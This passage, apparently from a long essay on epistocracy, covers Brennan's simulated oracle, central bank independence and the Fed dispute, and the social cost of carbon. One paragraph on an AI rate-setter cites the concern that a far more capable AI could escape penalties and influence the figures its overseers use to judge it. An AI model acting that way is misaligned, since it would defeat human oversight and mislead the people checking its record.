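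He prefers to leave authoritarian attitudes out of the model. He argues that people may be born with a tendency towards them, but that learning about politics early in life may affect whether the tendency appears. Controlling for the attitudes would then hide part of the effect of knowledge. That is a reasonable argument, but the attitudes might also make people less interested in politics, in which case leaving them out would attribute effects of temperament to knowledge. Nobody can settle this with a survey that questioned each person once.

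Experiments like Gilens's avoid the problem because the researcher randomly chooses who learns the fact. But they measure the effect of learning one or two facts, while the simulated oracle requires an estimate of how people would vote after years of paying attention. Another option is to inform real people and let them vote, as in López-Guerra's lottery. Ahlstrom-Vij objects that a few days of instruction can't give people the habits of thought that make them well informed. López-Guerra (2021) replies that such sceptics haven't given enough reason to think the lottery would do worse than the simulated oracle. His scheme at least doesn't rely on hypothetical opinions, since the people selected make up their own minds.

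There is also evidence that knowledgeable people can be worse at assessing arguments that go against their own side. Gibbons calls this the problem of epistocratic irrationality, though he argues that epistocrats can overcome it. If they can't, the simulated oracle would spread the bias of each group's informed members to the rest of the group.

### Who writes the test?

Brennan expects parties to try to rig the test. He suggests using a test that most people already accept, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting the public choose the questions by an ordinary democratic vote. He thinks voters may be able to tell what a competent voter should know even if they can't answer hard questions about trade or immigration.

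Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the choice of questions matters less than one might expect. People who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others, and researchers have found that as few as five questions give scores that match interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. But Gilens found that a test can rank people accurately by general knowledge and still miss the facts that would change their minds about a particular law. Someone might correctly name the Speaker of the House and the foreign leaders on the list while believing that crime is rising when it is falling, and the model would still treat her opinion on prisons as enlightened.

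Choosing which facts are relevant also involves choosing ends. A test full of economics questions counts the people who know most about growth and prices as informed, and a test about prisons and policing might pick out different people. Brennan himself discusses an election in which one candidate would help the economy but weaken civil liberties, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A reasonable person could think that economic knowledge is irrelevant in that election.

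Another problem is that the scheme relies on voters to report their personal details honestly. In the tax example, an informed rich man could make his vote count about three times as much by claiming to be poor.

### What the voters contribute

In that example, the 600 people who failed the test have no effect on the simulated result. If all 400 uninformed poor people turned against the tax, support in a plain vote would fall from 51% to 23%, but the simulated result would still be 45%.

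Real surveys contain too few people of each exact type for this method, so statisticians pool data across types. The simplest way is to fit a linear model that assumes knowledge changes everyone's support by the same amount. The opinions of uninformed people then affect the result, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 more of the uninformed rich decide to support the tax. Support rises from 51% to 53% in a plain vote but falls from 45% to 43.4% in the simulated one. The new supporters have widened the gap in support between informed and uninformed people, so the statistician concludes that knowledge turns people against the tax more strongly than she had thought. She then applies the larger correction to everyone who failed the test, including the uninformed poor.

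The simulated oracle therefore separates correspondence from influence, which usually go together in an election. A law can correspond to a citizen's will, meaning it matches what he wants, even if he had no influence on it. If the model is accurate, the simulated result corresponds to what citizens would want if they knew more. But many of them have no more influence over it than patients have over the results of a medical survey, and some have influence that works against them.

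Ahlstrom-Vij does not think this matters much. His view is results-based, in that he regards voting as a means of getting a government that follows people's preferences, and he thinks that for political purposes their real preferences are their informed ones. If someone insists that democracy requires voting and that this doesn't count as voting, he says, "so much the worse for 'democracy'". Rousseau would have objected even to a perfect model, since he thought that only the people's free vote could show that a proposal agreed with their will.

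Althaus made more modest claims for his method. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), he distinguishes binding collective decisions, which elections produce, from collective preferences, which polls can also reveal. He wanted politicians to be more careful about treating polls as the will of the people. Brennan's scheme would make an estimated preference into a binding decision. A country could instead publish the estimate as advice a month before a real vote, like the tax forecast that parliament might use, and people could change their minds or ignore it.

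### The competence principle

Brennan wants to correct elections because he thinks incompetent voters wrong the people they help to govern. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he asks us to imagine three juries. The first ignores the trial and finds the defendant guilty. The second bases its verdict on wishful thinking and strange conspiracy theories. The third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. In each case, Brennan says, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the state has no right to enforce it.

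He draws the full version of his competence principle from these cases. On this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Each decision has to meet this standard separately. If a jury ignores the evidence in one trial, its good work in other trials doesn't make up for that. A correct verdict also fails the standard if the jury reached it by bad reasoning.

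Brennan applies the same principle to elections, because governments also make serious decisions and force people to live with them. A vote gives a person some power over everyone else, so he thinks Estlund's question of who made the expert boss applies to ordinary voters too. He expects them to use this power badly because they have little reason to learn. You would probably study for an introductory economics exam if passing earned you $10 million, but not if it gave you only one chance in 100 million of getting the money. The chance that one vote will decide an election is also tiny. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) quotes Caplan's related point that markets charge people a "user fee" for being irrational and elections do not.

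Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, Estlund's claim that any voter exam would be unjust because some reasonable person could reject it. He then argues that universal suffrage is worse. Countries already exclude 17-year-olds as incompetent, although some would vote well, and most people regard this as a small injustice, if any. Brennan thinks a decent exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

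The comparisons with voting ages and juries are both doubtful. Nearly everyone excluded by a voting age will be able to vote in a few years, but an exam could exclude the same people all their lives. Brennan's answer is that almost anyone willing to study could pass. A judge overturns a jury's verdict when there is proof that particular jurors ignored the evidence. Surveys show that many voters know little about politics, but they don't show that the electorate as a whole chose badly in a given election. The taxpayer also has a vote, whereas the defendant does not sit on the jury.

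The simulated oracle may not satisfy the principle either. Suppose twelve jurors sleep through a trial and the judge asks a statistician how they would have voted if they had listened. Her answer might be accurate, but nobody on the jury has weighed the evidence, and Brennan's principle is about how a body reaches its decisions. The scheme fits better with his instrumentalist argument on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, where he says that a country should adopt epistocracy if some form of it would work better than democracy, flaws included, and may choose either if they work equally well. He admits that nobody has enough evidence to say which is better.

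### Whether crowds are wiser than their members

A defender of democracy can accept that most voters know little and still deny that the electorate as a whole is incompetent. The oldest argument for this position is Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that voters are right slightly more often than not and make their errors independently.

Suppose each voter is right 51% of the time. In a typical election with 1,001 voters, chance moves the share of correct votes about 1.6 points above or below 51%, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, chance typically moves the share by only half a point, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

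The theorem works just as strongly in the other direction. If each of the 10,001 voters is right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose that in half of all elections a misleading story reaches everyone and lowers each voter's chance of being right to 47%, while in the other half the chance is 55%. Each voter is still right 51% of the time overall, but voters now tend to be wrong in the same elections.

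| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | 56% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 51% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 50% |

When voters share errors, adding voters beyond the first few hundred makes the majority's judgement worse. A large crowd almost always follows the shared story, so whether it is right depends on whether the story is good.

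A related argument, known as the miracle of aggregation, starts from a small group of informed voters. If 200 out of 10,000 voters know which option is better and the rest guess at random, the guesses nearly cancel out and the better option wins about 98% of the time. But if each guesser has a 49% chance of being right, the better option wins only about half the time. Althaus and Caplan found that uninformed people's opinions lean in particular directions, and errors that lean the same way do not cancel out. This is why their studies matter so much to Brennan.

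The philosopher Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* (2019), credits Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann with showing that the theorem holds under much looser conditions than critics suppose. He still thinks the theorem is a weak basis for democracy, because it is extremely hard to find out whether the average voter does better than chance. Poorly informed voters may also correct some of the problem themselves by abstaining. In a mathematical model by the economist Joseph McMurray, in *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013), voters share the same goal, and some who have poor information leave the decision to others who know more.

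The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on differences in how people think. Experts with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem, while someone who thinks about it differently may see the next step. Landemore concludes that, with good deliberation and proper use of majority rule, a democratic procedure is likely to decide most political problems better than any undemocratic one, including a council of experts. She adds that nobody can know in advance which skills future problems will require, so including everyone is safer than trying to select a clever and varied few.

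Vandamme lists several objections to Landemore's argument. Some critics dispute the mathematical theorem she uses. Others doubt that it applies to large societies, since its evidence comes from simpler problems. José-Luis Martí points out that a country could keep most of its variety and still exclude some people who add nothing to it, so the argument supports including many people but perhaps not everybody.

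Vandamme argues that good decisions must be impartial as well as clever. Rulers who choose efficient means may still use them to favour their own group. He thinks equal votes and the power to remove representatives protect people against this, though very imperfectly. The simulated oracle counts every group in proportion to its size, so it meets part of his concern. But it would make it harder for voters to punish a bad government, because their anger would count only after the statistician had estimated how angry they would be if informed.

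### How democracies have performed

To apply any of these arguments, we need to know how often voters are right, and people disagree about that. Michael Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* discusses a dilemma that Fabienne Peter raised. If a town's engineer can tell whether a planned bridge is stable, there is no point in voting on it. If nobody can identify the right answer, it seems that nobody can show that voting finds it. Hannon proposes judging democracies on matters where people mostly agree about what counts as success, such as famine, economic growth and health, and then assuming that they perform similarly on other matters.

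The economist Amartya Sen famously claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Governments that face elections and newspapers have strong reasons to prevent one. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people under a government that faced neither, while India has avoided famine on a comparable scale since independence. Critics point to Malawi, where a food crisis killed at least several hundred people in 2002, eight years after its first multi-party election in decades. Sen himself, writing with Jean Drèze, noted that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine did in total. Democracy seems to protect people much better against sudden disasters, which make news, than against constant hunger and disease.

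*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimated that countries that became democratic between 1960 and 2010 had incomes per head about 20% higher after 25 years than they would otherwise have had, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The estimate adjusts for each country's income in the years before the change, because countries often become democratic after a slump and the recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. By contrast, *Democracy and Economic Growth* (Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu, 2008) combined 483 estimates from 84 studies and found no direct effect on growth, only indirect benefits through education, lower inflation and political stability.

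The evidence on health is similarly mixed. Bollyky and colleagues (2019, *Lancet*) found that adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, was about 3% higher on average ten years after a country became democratic. Michael Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, found little or no effect on deaths of infants and young children. He argued that earlier studies had left out autocracies with good health records because those governments published too little data.

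Brennan accepts that democracies do better than other existing governments, and writes that the best governments in the world are all democracies with universal suffrage. But the non-democracies in these studies were dictatorships, monarchies and one-party states, so their record is little help in predicting how government by simulated oracle would perform. No country has tried it. Brennan would begin with a voter exam in a single American state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire, and extend it if it worked. He admits that the governments most in need of better voters are the least likely to run such an exam fairly.

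## Independent central banks

No country has tried government by simulated oracle, but most rich democracies let a small group of unelected experts set interest rates. A central bank controls the rate at which commercial banks lend to each other overnight, and mortgage and business loan rates tend to follow it. When the rate goes up, people borrow and spend less, firms hire fewer workers and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effects.

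In the United States, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Since 1977 the law has required it to aim for maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Twelve people vote on its target interest rate. Seven are governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered terms of up to 14 years. The president can remove them only "for cause". The other five run regional Federal Reserve banks and are not appointed by politicians. Congress can change any of these rules by passing a law.

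Britain separates ends from means more cleanly than the United States does. Since 1997 the government has set an inflation target, now 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate it thinks will meet it. The Treasury can overrule the committee for a limited time in an economic emergency, though it has never done so. American law sets no numerical target, and Fed officials adopted their own of 2% in 2012, so they have chosen part of the end as well as the means.

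### Why governments give up the power

The usual reason for making central banks independent is that elected officials always have a motive to create a short-lived boom. Rost (2026) repeats this reason in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* while asking whether an AI could govern. In 1971 and 1972 Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easy money before the presidential election. Inflation was over 12% by the end of 1974, although oil prices and the end of wage and price controls explain part of the rise.

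An example with invented numbers shows how the temptation works. Unemployment is normally 5%. Employers and unions agree on wages at the start of each year, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation is two percentage points higher than expected, labour is cheap, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls by one percentage point. If inflation is two percentage points lower than expected, unemployment rises by one percentage point. Voters take 16 points off the government's score for each percentage point of unemployment, and further points equal to the square of the inflation rate.

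| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government allows | Unemployment | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 84 |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 80 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 2% | 6% | 100 |

The government promises 2% inflation and people believe it. In an election year it does better by allowing 4%, since it loses 80 marks instead of 84. The next year people expect 4%. The government would now lose 100 marks by going back to 2% and 96 by staying at 4%, so it stays. The country ends up with twice the inflation and the same unemployment, and voters are less happy by their own scale.

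The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the general argument in 1977. It does not depend on elections or dishonest politicians, because a government that honestly did its best for voters each year would get the same result. Economists have found only modest evidence that governments create booms before elections, so the general argument probably matters more than the electoral one. The remedy is to give the decision to people who care about keeping inflation at 2% and do not face election.

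This is an unusual reason for handing power to experts. The officials may know more than ministers, but they would be useful even if they didn't, because people believe their promises of low inflation. It also creates a problem for the authorship view, which in Rousseau's version requires that delegated power can be taken back. The easier it is for a government to take back control of interest rates, the less reason people have to believe those promises.

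### The evidence on inflation

The best-known early study is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries, based mostly on the banks' legal arrangements, and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and inflation of about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so on average lower inflation did not seem to worsen either.

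A comparison of sixteen countries can't show that the law caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that banks and other lenders dislike inflation, and that where they are politically strong they get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have punished an inflationary government whatever the law was. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that central bank independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

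Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, turnover among governors was a better guide to inflation. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower rates, and official inflation passed 85% in 2022. But the link between turnover and inflation doesn't prove that dismissals cause inflation, because governments also dismiss governors when inflation is already high.

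Later work is somewhat more favourable to independence. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found that independence lowered inflation even after they corrected for journals' preference for striking results, though the strongest results came from simple comparisons of rich countries. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) compared countries before and after central bank reforms. Reform lowered inflation where the constitution limited rulers moderately, but did little where rulers could ignore the law or already faced strong limits. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013.

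Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses records of contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and relies on Nixon's dealings with Burns to identify which contacts involved pressure. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises American prices by roughly 7% over the following decade and has little effect on output. This method comes closer to showing cause, but the estimate depends heavily on one president.

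Central bank independence did not prevent the inflation that followed the pandemic, which reached 9.1% in the United States and went higher in Britain and the euro area. Judging by the evidence as a whole, independence probably lowers inflation in countries whose governments respect it, but nobody has established by how much.

### Tucker's tests

Even if independence works, giving this power to unelected people needs a justification. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tries to provide one in *Unelected Power* (2018). Rost summarises his conditions as a clear but limited mandate, transparency and explicit limits on the scope of the delegation. Tucker also restricts which powers a legislature may delegate. The legislature must be able to state a goal that outsiders can monitor, the public's preferences about that goal must be reasonably settled, and the officials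 must not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses.

Monetary policy does well on the first test because statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, which anyone can compare with the 2% target. It is less clear how well the officials have done, because interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, and other things affect prices too. NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026) cites a figure of 3.7% for American inflation late in the year. Analysts attribute much of the rise to the Iran war's effect on energy costs. A critic can reply that the Fed should have raised rates earlier, and the monthly figure can't show whether that is right.

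On the second test, almost nobody wants high inflation, and politicians who preside over it tend to suffer politically. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) attributes the Republicans' loss of Congress in November 2026 to the cost of energy, housing, groceries and health care. But people can agree that 10% inflation is too much without agreeing on whether the target should be 2% or 3%. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, suggested with two colleagues that a 4% target might be better, because it would leave more room to cut interest rates in a slump. The public also hasn't settled how much unemployment it would accept to bring inflation down.

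The third test is the hardest, because interest rates redistribute money between debtors and savers. When rates rise by one percentage point, a family with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about $3,000 more a year, and a retired couple with $300,000 in savings receives about $3,000 more. Unexpected inflation moves money from lenders to debtors. If prices rise by 3.7% when everyone expected 2%, a fixed-rate debt of $300,000 loses about $5,000 more of its real value in a year than the lender expected. Central banks also buy bonds to push down long-term rates, which raises the price of shares and other assets. The Bank of England reported in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held about 40% of the financial assets that its purchases had made more valuable.

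Defenders of independence answer that every policy affects who has what, and that Tucker's test applies to choices rather than effects. An official who raises rates to hit a target isn't deciding that savers deserve more, and parliament can use taxes to compensate the losers. This answer works when the target determines the rate, but often it does not. Suppose that lowering inflation by one point takes two extra points of unemployment for a year. Getting from 3.7% to 2% then takes 3.4 extra points of unemployment for one year, or a bit more than one extra point for three years. The fast route puts many more people out of work at once, and the slow one leaves savers losing money for longer. Both end in "price stability", so that goal doesn't determine which route officials should take.

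The phrase also leaves open questions such as which prices to count and whether to make up for past mistakes. The euro area's main index, for example, leaves out most of the cost of owning a home. The price of carbon more sharply raises the larger question of whether any measure can be neutral between ends. Tucker accepts that central banks can stray into choices that belong to politicians, and wants clearer legal limits on their asset purchases. Ordinary interest-rate decisions pass his third test only if the legislature says how much weight jobs should get, which American law doesn't do.

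### Citizens who choose ends

Tucker's tests fit a more general picture of democracy that the American philosopher Thomas Christiano set out in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). In his account, citizens choose their society's aims and how to trade them off, and politicians, officials and experts find the means. Citizens remain the authors of the laws in the sense that matters most, without having to understand bond markets. Futarchy would keep this division but let betting markets pick the means.

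Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, raise two problems for this picture. The first is that citizens can't easily tell whether officials are pursuing the chosen aim. If voters ask for the smallest possible gap in wealth between racial groups, and a politician narrows it and claims that nobody could have done more, voters need a great deal of expertise to check the claim. The second is that people disagree about which things are means and which are ends. Citizens might ask legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life and get a bill that bans both handguns and abortion, when many of them would regard the rights they had lost as ends.

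Monetary policy gives citizens an unusually good answer to the first problem because the target is a published number, but it still faces the second. Higher interest rates lower inflation partly by putting people out of work. An official whose only goal is 2% inflation would treat that unemployment as part of the means, but having a job is one of the things workers want from economic policy. Congress recognised this by listing employment among the Fed's goals, which left officials to balance the two.

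### Elected representatives as experts

Landa and Pevnick doubt that citizens choose the ends in any detail, even in ordinary politics. They see representative democracy as rule by a few and defend it as an acceptable kind of epistocracy. Their argument does not require anyone to identify the wise in advance. Brennan complains that voters have little reason to learn, but a legislator has more, because her vote might decide whether a tax bill passes. Landa and Pevnick call this the pivotality effect. She also has a reason to use what she learns for the voters' benefit, because she wants to keep her seat, and Landa and Pevnick call this the accountability effect.

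These effects would make almost anyone more competent, even if all citizens started out equal, so the argument avoids both the question "why them and not me?" and the demographic objection. Elections may also select people who are better at the job. If some shared bias makes officeholders govern badly, voters can see the bad results and replace them. Voters need to judge only results, which is easier than judging policies. Landa and Pevnick admit that many actual democracies are not designed well enough to get these benefits, and that campaign money and other flaws can prevent them.

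The argument fits central bankers badly. A Fed governor has one of twelve votes on interest rates, so the pivotality effect is strong, but she never faces the voters. Landa and Pevnick suspect that pivotality without accountability may be worse than having neither, because a powerful official who isn't accountable can use her power for herself. They also say that politicians pander more when a long time passes between a decision and its results. A rate cut creates jobs well before it raises prices. This delay is a reason to keep interest rates away from elected politicians, but it also makes elections a poor check on monetary policy, so a central bank needs some other check.

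Rost lists three checks on central banks. The banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their heads have to answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose the heads' successors. He points out that the checks work separately. Even if a bank explains itself badly, it still has to face a committee that understands the subject, and the committee's staff economists can judge for themselves whether the bank is hitting its target.

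Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* defends rule by expert institutions within their own fields, but counts an institution as epistocratic only if its authority comes from its expertise. The Fed's authority comes from a statute, so by this standard it belongs to a democracy that relies on experts. Jeffrey also suggests that some agencies would work better if other experts, rather than the president, chose their heads. At a central bank, this might improve appointments but would remove one of Rost's three checks.

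### Who can take the power back?

The current dispute over the Fed tests whether Americans can still take back the power they delegated, and who may do it for them. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Biden had appointed, accusing her of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies it and says he wants to remove her to get lower interest rates. No president had tried to remove a governor before. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal in the lower courts, because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the accusation.

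AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) explains that the judges left "for cause" largely undefined. They rejected both Trump's claim that courts can't review his reasons and the strict standard that Cook's lawyers proposed. In a separate case that day, the Court let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. The law professor Kathryn Judge thinks this weakens the Fed too, since it is now the only agency of its kind.

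Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts: "Any change in that scheme must come from Congress, not the courts." The most important point for revocability is that Congress delegated this power and can take it back. Trump's attempt to fire a governor would achieve much the same result without a new law, by letting him replace officials until the committee voted his way. Someone who cares about authorship might side with him because he won a national election and has never hidden his wish for lower rates, but voters also elected the members of Congress who made and kept the law, and a president who dislikes it can ask them to change it.

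Cook was still a Fed governor in early December 2026. The White House had set up a three-member panel, including Trump's chief economic adviser, to consider whether there was cause to fire her. The panel planned to hold a hearing that month, but her lawyers said she would not attend because the outcome was predetermined (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Trump chose the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, but had appointed only three of the seven governors. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed* reports that the Democrats' victory in the November Senate elections lets them block any new nominee, so even a successful dismissal might only leave an empty seat. The Fed's rate-setting committee raised rates in September for the first time since 2023. On 3 December Trump again called for a cut, days before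 a meeting at which the committee was expected to raise rates again.

So far the delegation has held against the president, while voters have kept some influence through the Senate's power over appointments. Taking the power back altogether would be harder, because a new American law must pass both houses, usually with 60 of the 100 senators, and needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In Britain a simple majority in parliament could end the Bank of England's independence. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to amend, so the voters of one country can't take the power back unless their country leaves. This makes the European promise the strongest of the three by the argument from credibility, but the worst by Rousseau's standard.

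### An AI that sets interest rates

Milton Friedman used to suggest replacing the Fed with a computer that would increase the money supply at a steady rate. A modern version would be an AI that reads the economic data and sets the interest rate. It would pass Tucker's first test about as well as human central bankers do, because the target and the published inflation figure would be the same. The second test is about the public, so using an AI wouldn't change the result.

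The third test depends on how the AI gets its instructions. Even a simple formula involves choices about who gains and who loses. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed one for setting the Fed's interest rate. It starts with the inflation rate and adds two points, half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2%, and half the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 3.7% and normal output, the formula gives about 6.5%, far above the 3.75 to 4% range that the Fed kept in October. If output were 2% below normal, the result would be one point lower, or two points lower if the formula gave output twice as much weight. As with the jobs lost to a tax bill, no forecast can determine what that weight should be.

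An AI could make this choice more open than it is now. Voters can only guess at a Fed governor's weights from her votes. Congress could write an AI's weights into law and programmers could build them in, which would return a distributive choice to the legislature from the officials who now make it. But nobody can write down in advance how to respond to every war or banking crisis, and an AI that filled the gaps with its own judgement would fail the third test for the same reason as the human committee.

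Accountability would change more. Rost argues that the separate checks on central banks would fail together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers. They might not understand its explanations, legislators could not tell whether its answers were good, and it might be able to get around any penalty. It could also influence the figures they used to judge it. Judging its record would require knowing what would have happened under other interest rates, which is already difficult with human central banks. None of this applies to Taylor's formula, and much of it may not apply to a system that only forecasts inflation somewhat better than the Fed's staff do. Whether it does depends on how well legislators and their economists can still work out for themselves whether a decision was sensible.

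An AI that set interest rates might not completely solve Kydland and Prescott's problem, because somebody has to be able to correct or replace it, and that person might have an election to win even though the AI does not. If the president could order a change to its weights, people would have no more reason to believe in a 2% inflation target than if he set rates himself. At present, a president who wants lower rates has to get new governors through the Senate or show cause for removing the old ones. A country with an AI rate-setter would need rules about who may change the model that are at least as public as these.

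## The social cost of carbon and the measurement of good policy

Anyone can check a central bank against a published inflation figure, but most policies have no agreed measure of success. A rule that makes power stations cleaner raises electricity bills, prevents some deaths from smoke, and makes floods and heatwaves slightly less severe for centuries. Judging whether it is a good rule, or whether one lawmaker writes better rules than another, requires putting these effects on the same scale. American agencies have tried to do this for climate change with the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists and climate scientists have worked on this estimate for decades, so if any outcome measure could be kept separate from disputes about ends, this one should have been.

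Agencies use the social cost of carbon in cost-benefit analysis. If the figure is $50 a tonne, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions has a climate benefit of $50 million. The agency adds this to any other benefits and compares the total with the rule's cost. The practice became regular after 2008, when a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation for ignoring the value of the carbon emissions it would prevent. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

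### From a tonne of carbon to a price

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes how to calculate the social cost of carbon in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Analysts first project the world's population, income and emissions to 2300. A climate model then turns the emissions into temperatures. They run the model again with some extra carbon dioxide, and the difference between the two runs is the warming the extra carbon causes. Next, they estimate in dollars what that warming does to health, harvests, energy use and coasts. Finally, they convert the damage in each future year into today's money and add it up.

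The analysts don't know how fast the world will grow or how sensitive the climate is, so they repeat the calculation thousands of times with different assumptions and average the results. A small share of the runs end in very severe damage, which pulls the average up. Maureen Cropper, an economist whose review appears in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), called EPA's report a "huge advance". It still leaves out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, and the possibility that warming passes a threshold beyond which damage jumps. EPA notes that leaving a harm out amounts to valuing it at zero, and concludes that its figures are probably too low.

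The third step already involves a judgement about ends. The EPA averages three models of damage, and in one of them, by Kevin Rennert and colleagues, deaths from heat make up about half of the total. The model takes the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of preventing one death and scales it to each country's income, so a death in a country with a tenth of America's income per head counts as about $1 million. The lower value comes from defining benefits as what people would pay to avoid a harm, since poor people can pay less, and not from any fact about the climate.

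### Discounting

Much of the damage from a tonne emitted today will happen after the people who emitted it have died. Economists convert future damage into today's money by discounting. Money that earns 2% a year grows about sevenfold in a century, so $13.80 today would pay for $100 of damage in 100 years. At 3% it would take $5.20, and at 7% it would take 12 cents. Damage of D dollars in t years is worth D/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate.

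Suppose a rule for factory boilers would cost $80 million this year and prevent a million tonnes of emissions. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that each tonne would do $1,000 of damage, all of it 100 years from now.

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | Climate benefit of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $13.80 | $138 million | Passes |
| 3% | $5.20 | $52 million | Fails |
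| 7% | $0.12 | $1.2 million | Fails |

The rule passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate below about 2.6%. Two officials who agree on every fact about boilers and the climate could still disagree about whether to issue it.

The discount rate comes from a formula that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928, usually written r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of income per head. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a dollar will matter less to them, and η measures how quickly a dollar loses importance as people get richer. The ρ is an extra discount on people's welfare merely because they will live later. EPA's central estimate uses a ρ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24, which gives a rate of about 2% if incomes grow by 1.5% a year.

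Climate economists argued over these numbers in 2006 and 2007. The British economist Nicholas Stern thought that a person's date of birth was no reason to count her welfare for less, so he set ρ close to zero and got a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate, wanted the rate to match the returns people demand on investments, and used about 5.5%. The $100 of damage in a century is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's assumptions into his own model, the resulting carbon tax was about ten times higher.

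Part of this dispute is about facts. Anyone can look up what investments earn, and a better forecaster could improve the estimate of g, but no forecast can supply ρ. Nordhaus had a serious argument that a country could leave its descendants better off by investing the money elsewhere than by cutting emissions. But this supports his rate only if somebody actually invests the money for them, and market rates reflect the choices of people alive now.

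Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower one. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The $100 of damage is then worth either $37 or 12 cents today. The average of those two values is about $18.50, which is what a rate of 1.7% would give, while the average rate of 4% would give $2. For this reason, EPA's 2023 estimates use rates that start at 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% and then fall over time.

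### The official figures since 2010

A working group of officials and technical experts from several agencies produced the first common estimates under President Obama in 2010. It ran three models at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%, and added a fourth, higher figure for the small chance of very severe damage. The table shows the main estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, rounded and in 2020 dollars.

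| Year of estimate | President | Discount rate | Whose harm counts | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | 3% | The world's | 32 |
| 2013 | Obama | 3% | The world's | 53 |
| 2017 | Trump | 3% | Americans' | 7 |
| 2017 | Trump | 7% | Americans' | 1 |
| 2021 | Biden | 3% | The world's | 51 |
| 2023 | Biden | 2% | The world's | 190 |

The rise between 2010 and 2013 came from newer versions of the three models. The working group did not reconsider its discount rates, so this was a change in its view of the facts.

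The fall in 2017 had other causes. President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, a 2003 White House guide to cost-benefit analysis, on discount rates and harm abroad. Agencies then counted only physical damage inside the United States, using the same models as before. That alone cut the figure from about $50 to $7, and raising the discount rate to 7% cut it further to $1. EPA adds that the models missed many ways damage abroad would affect Americans.

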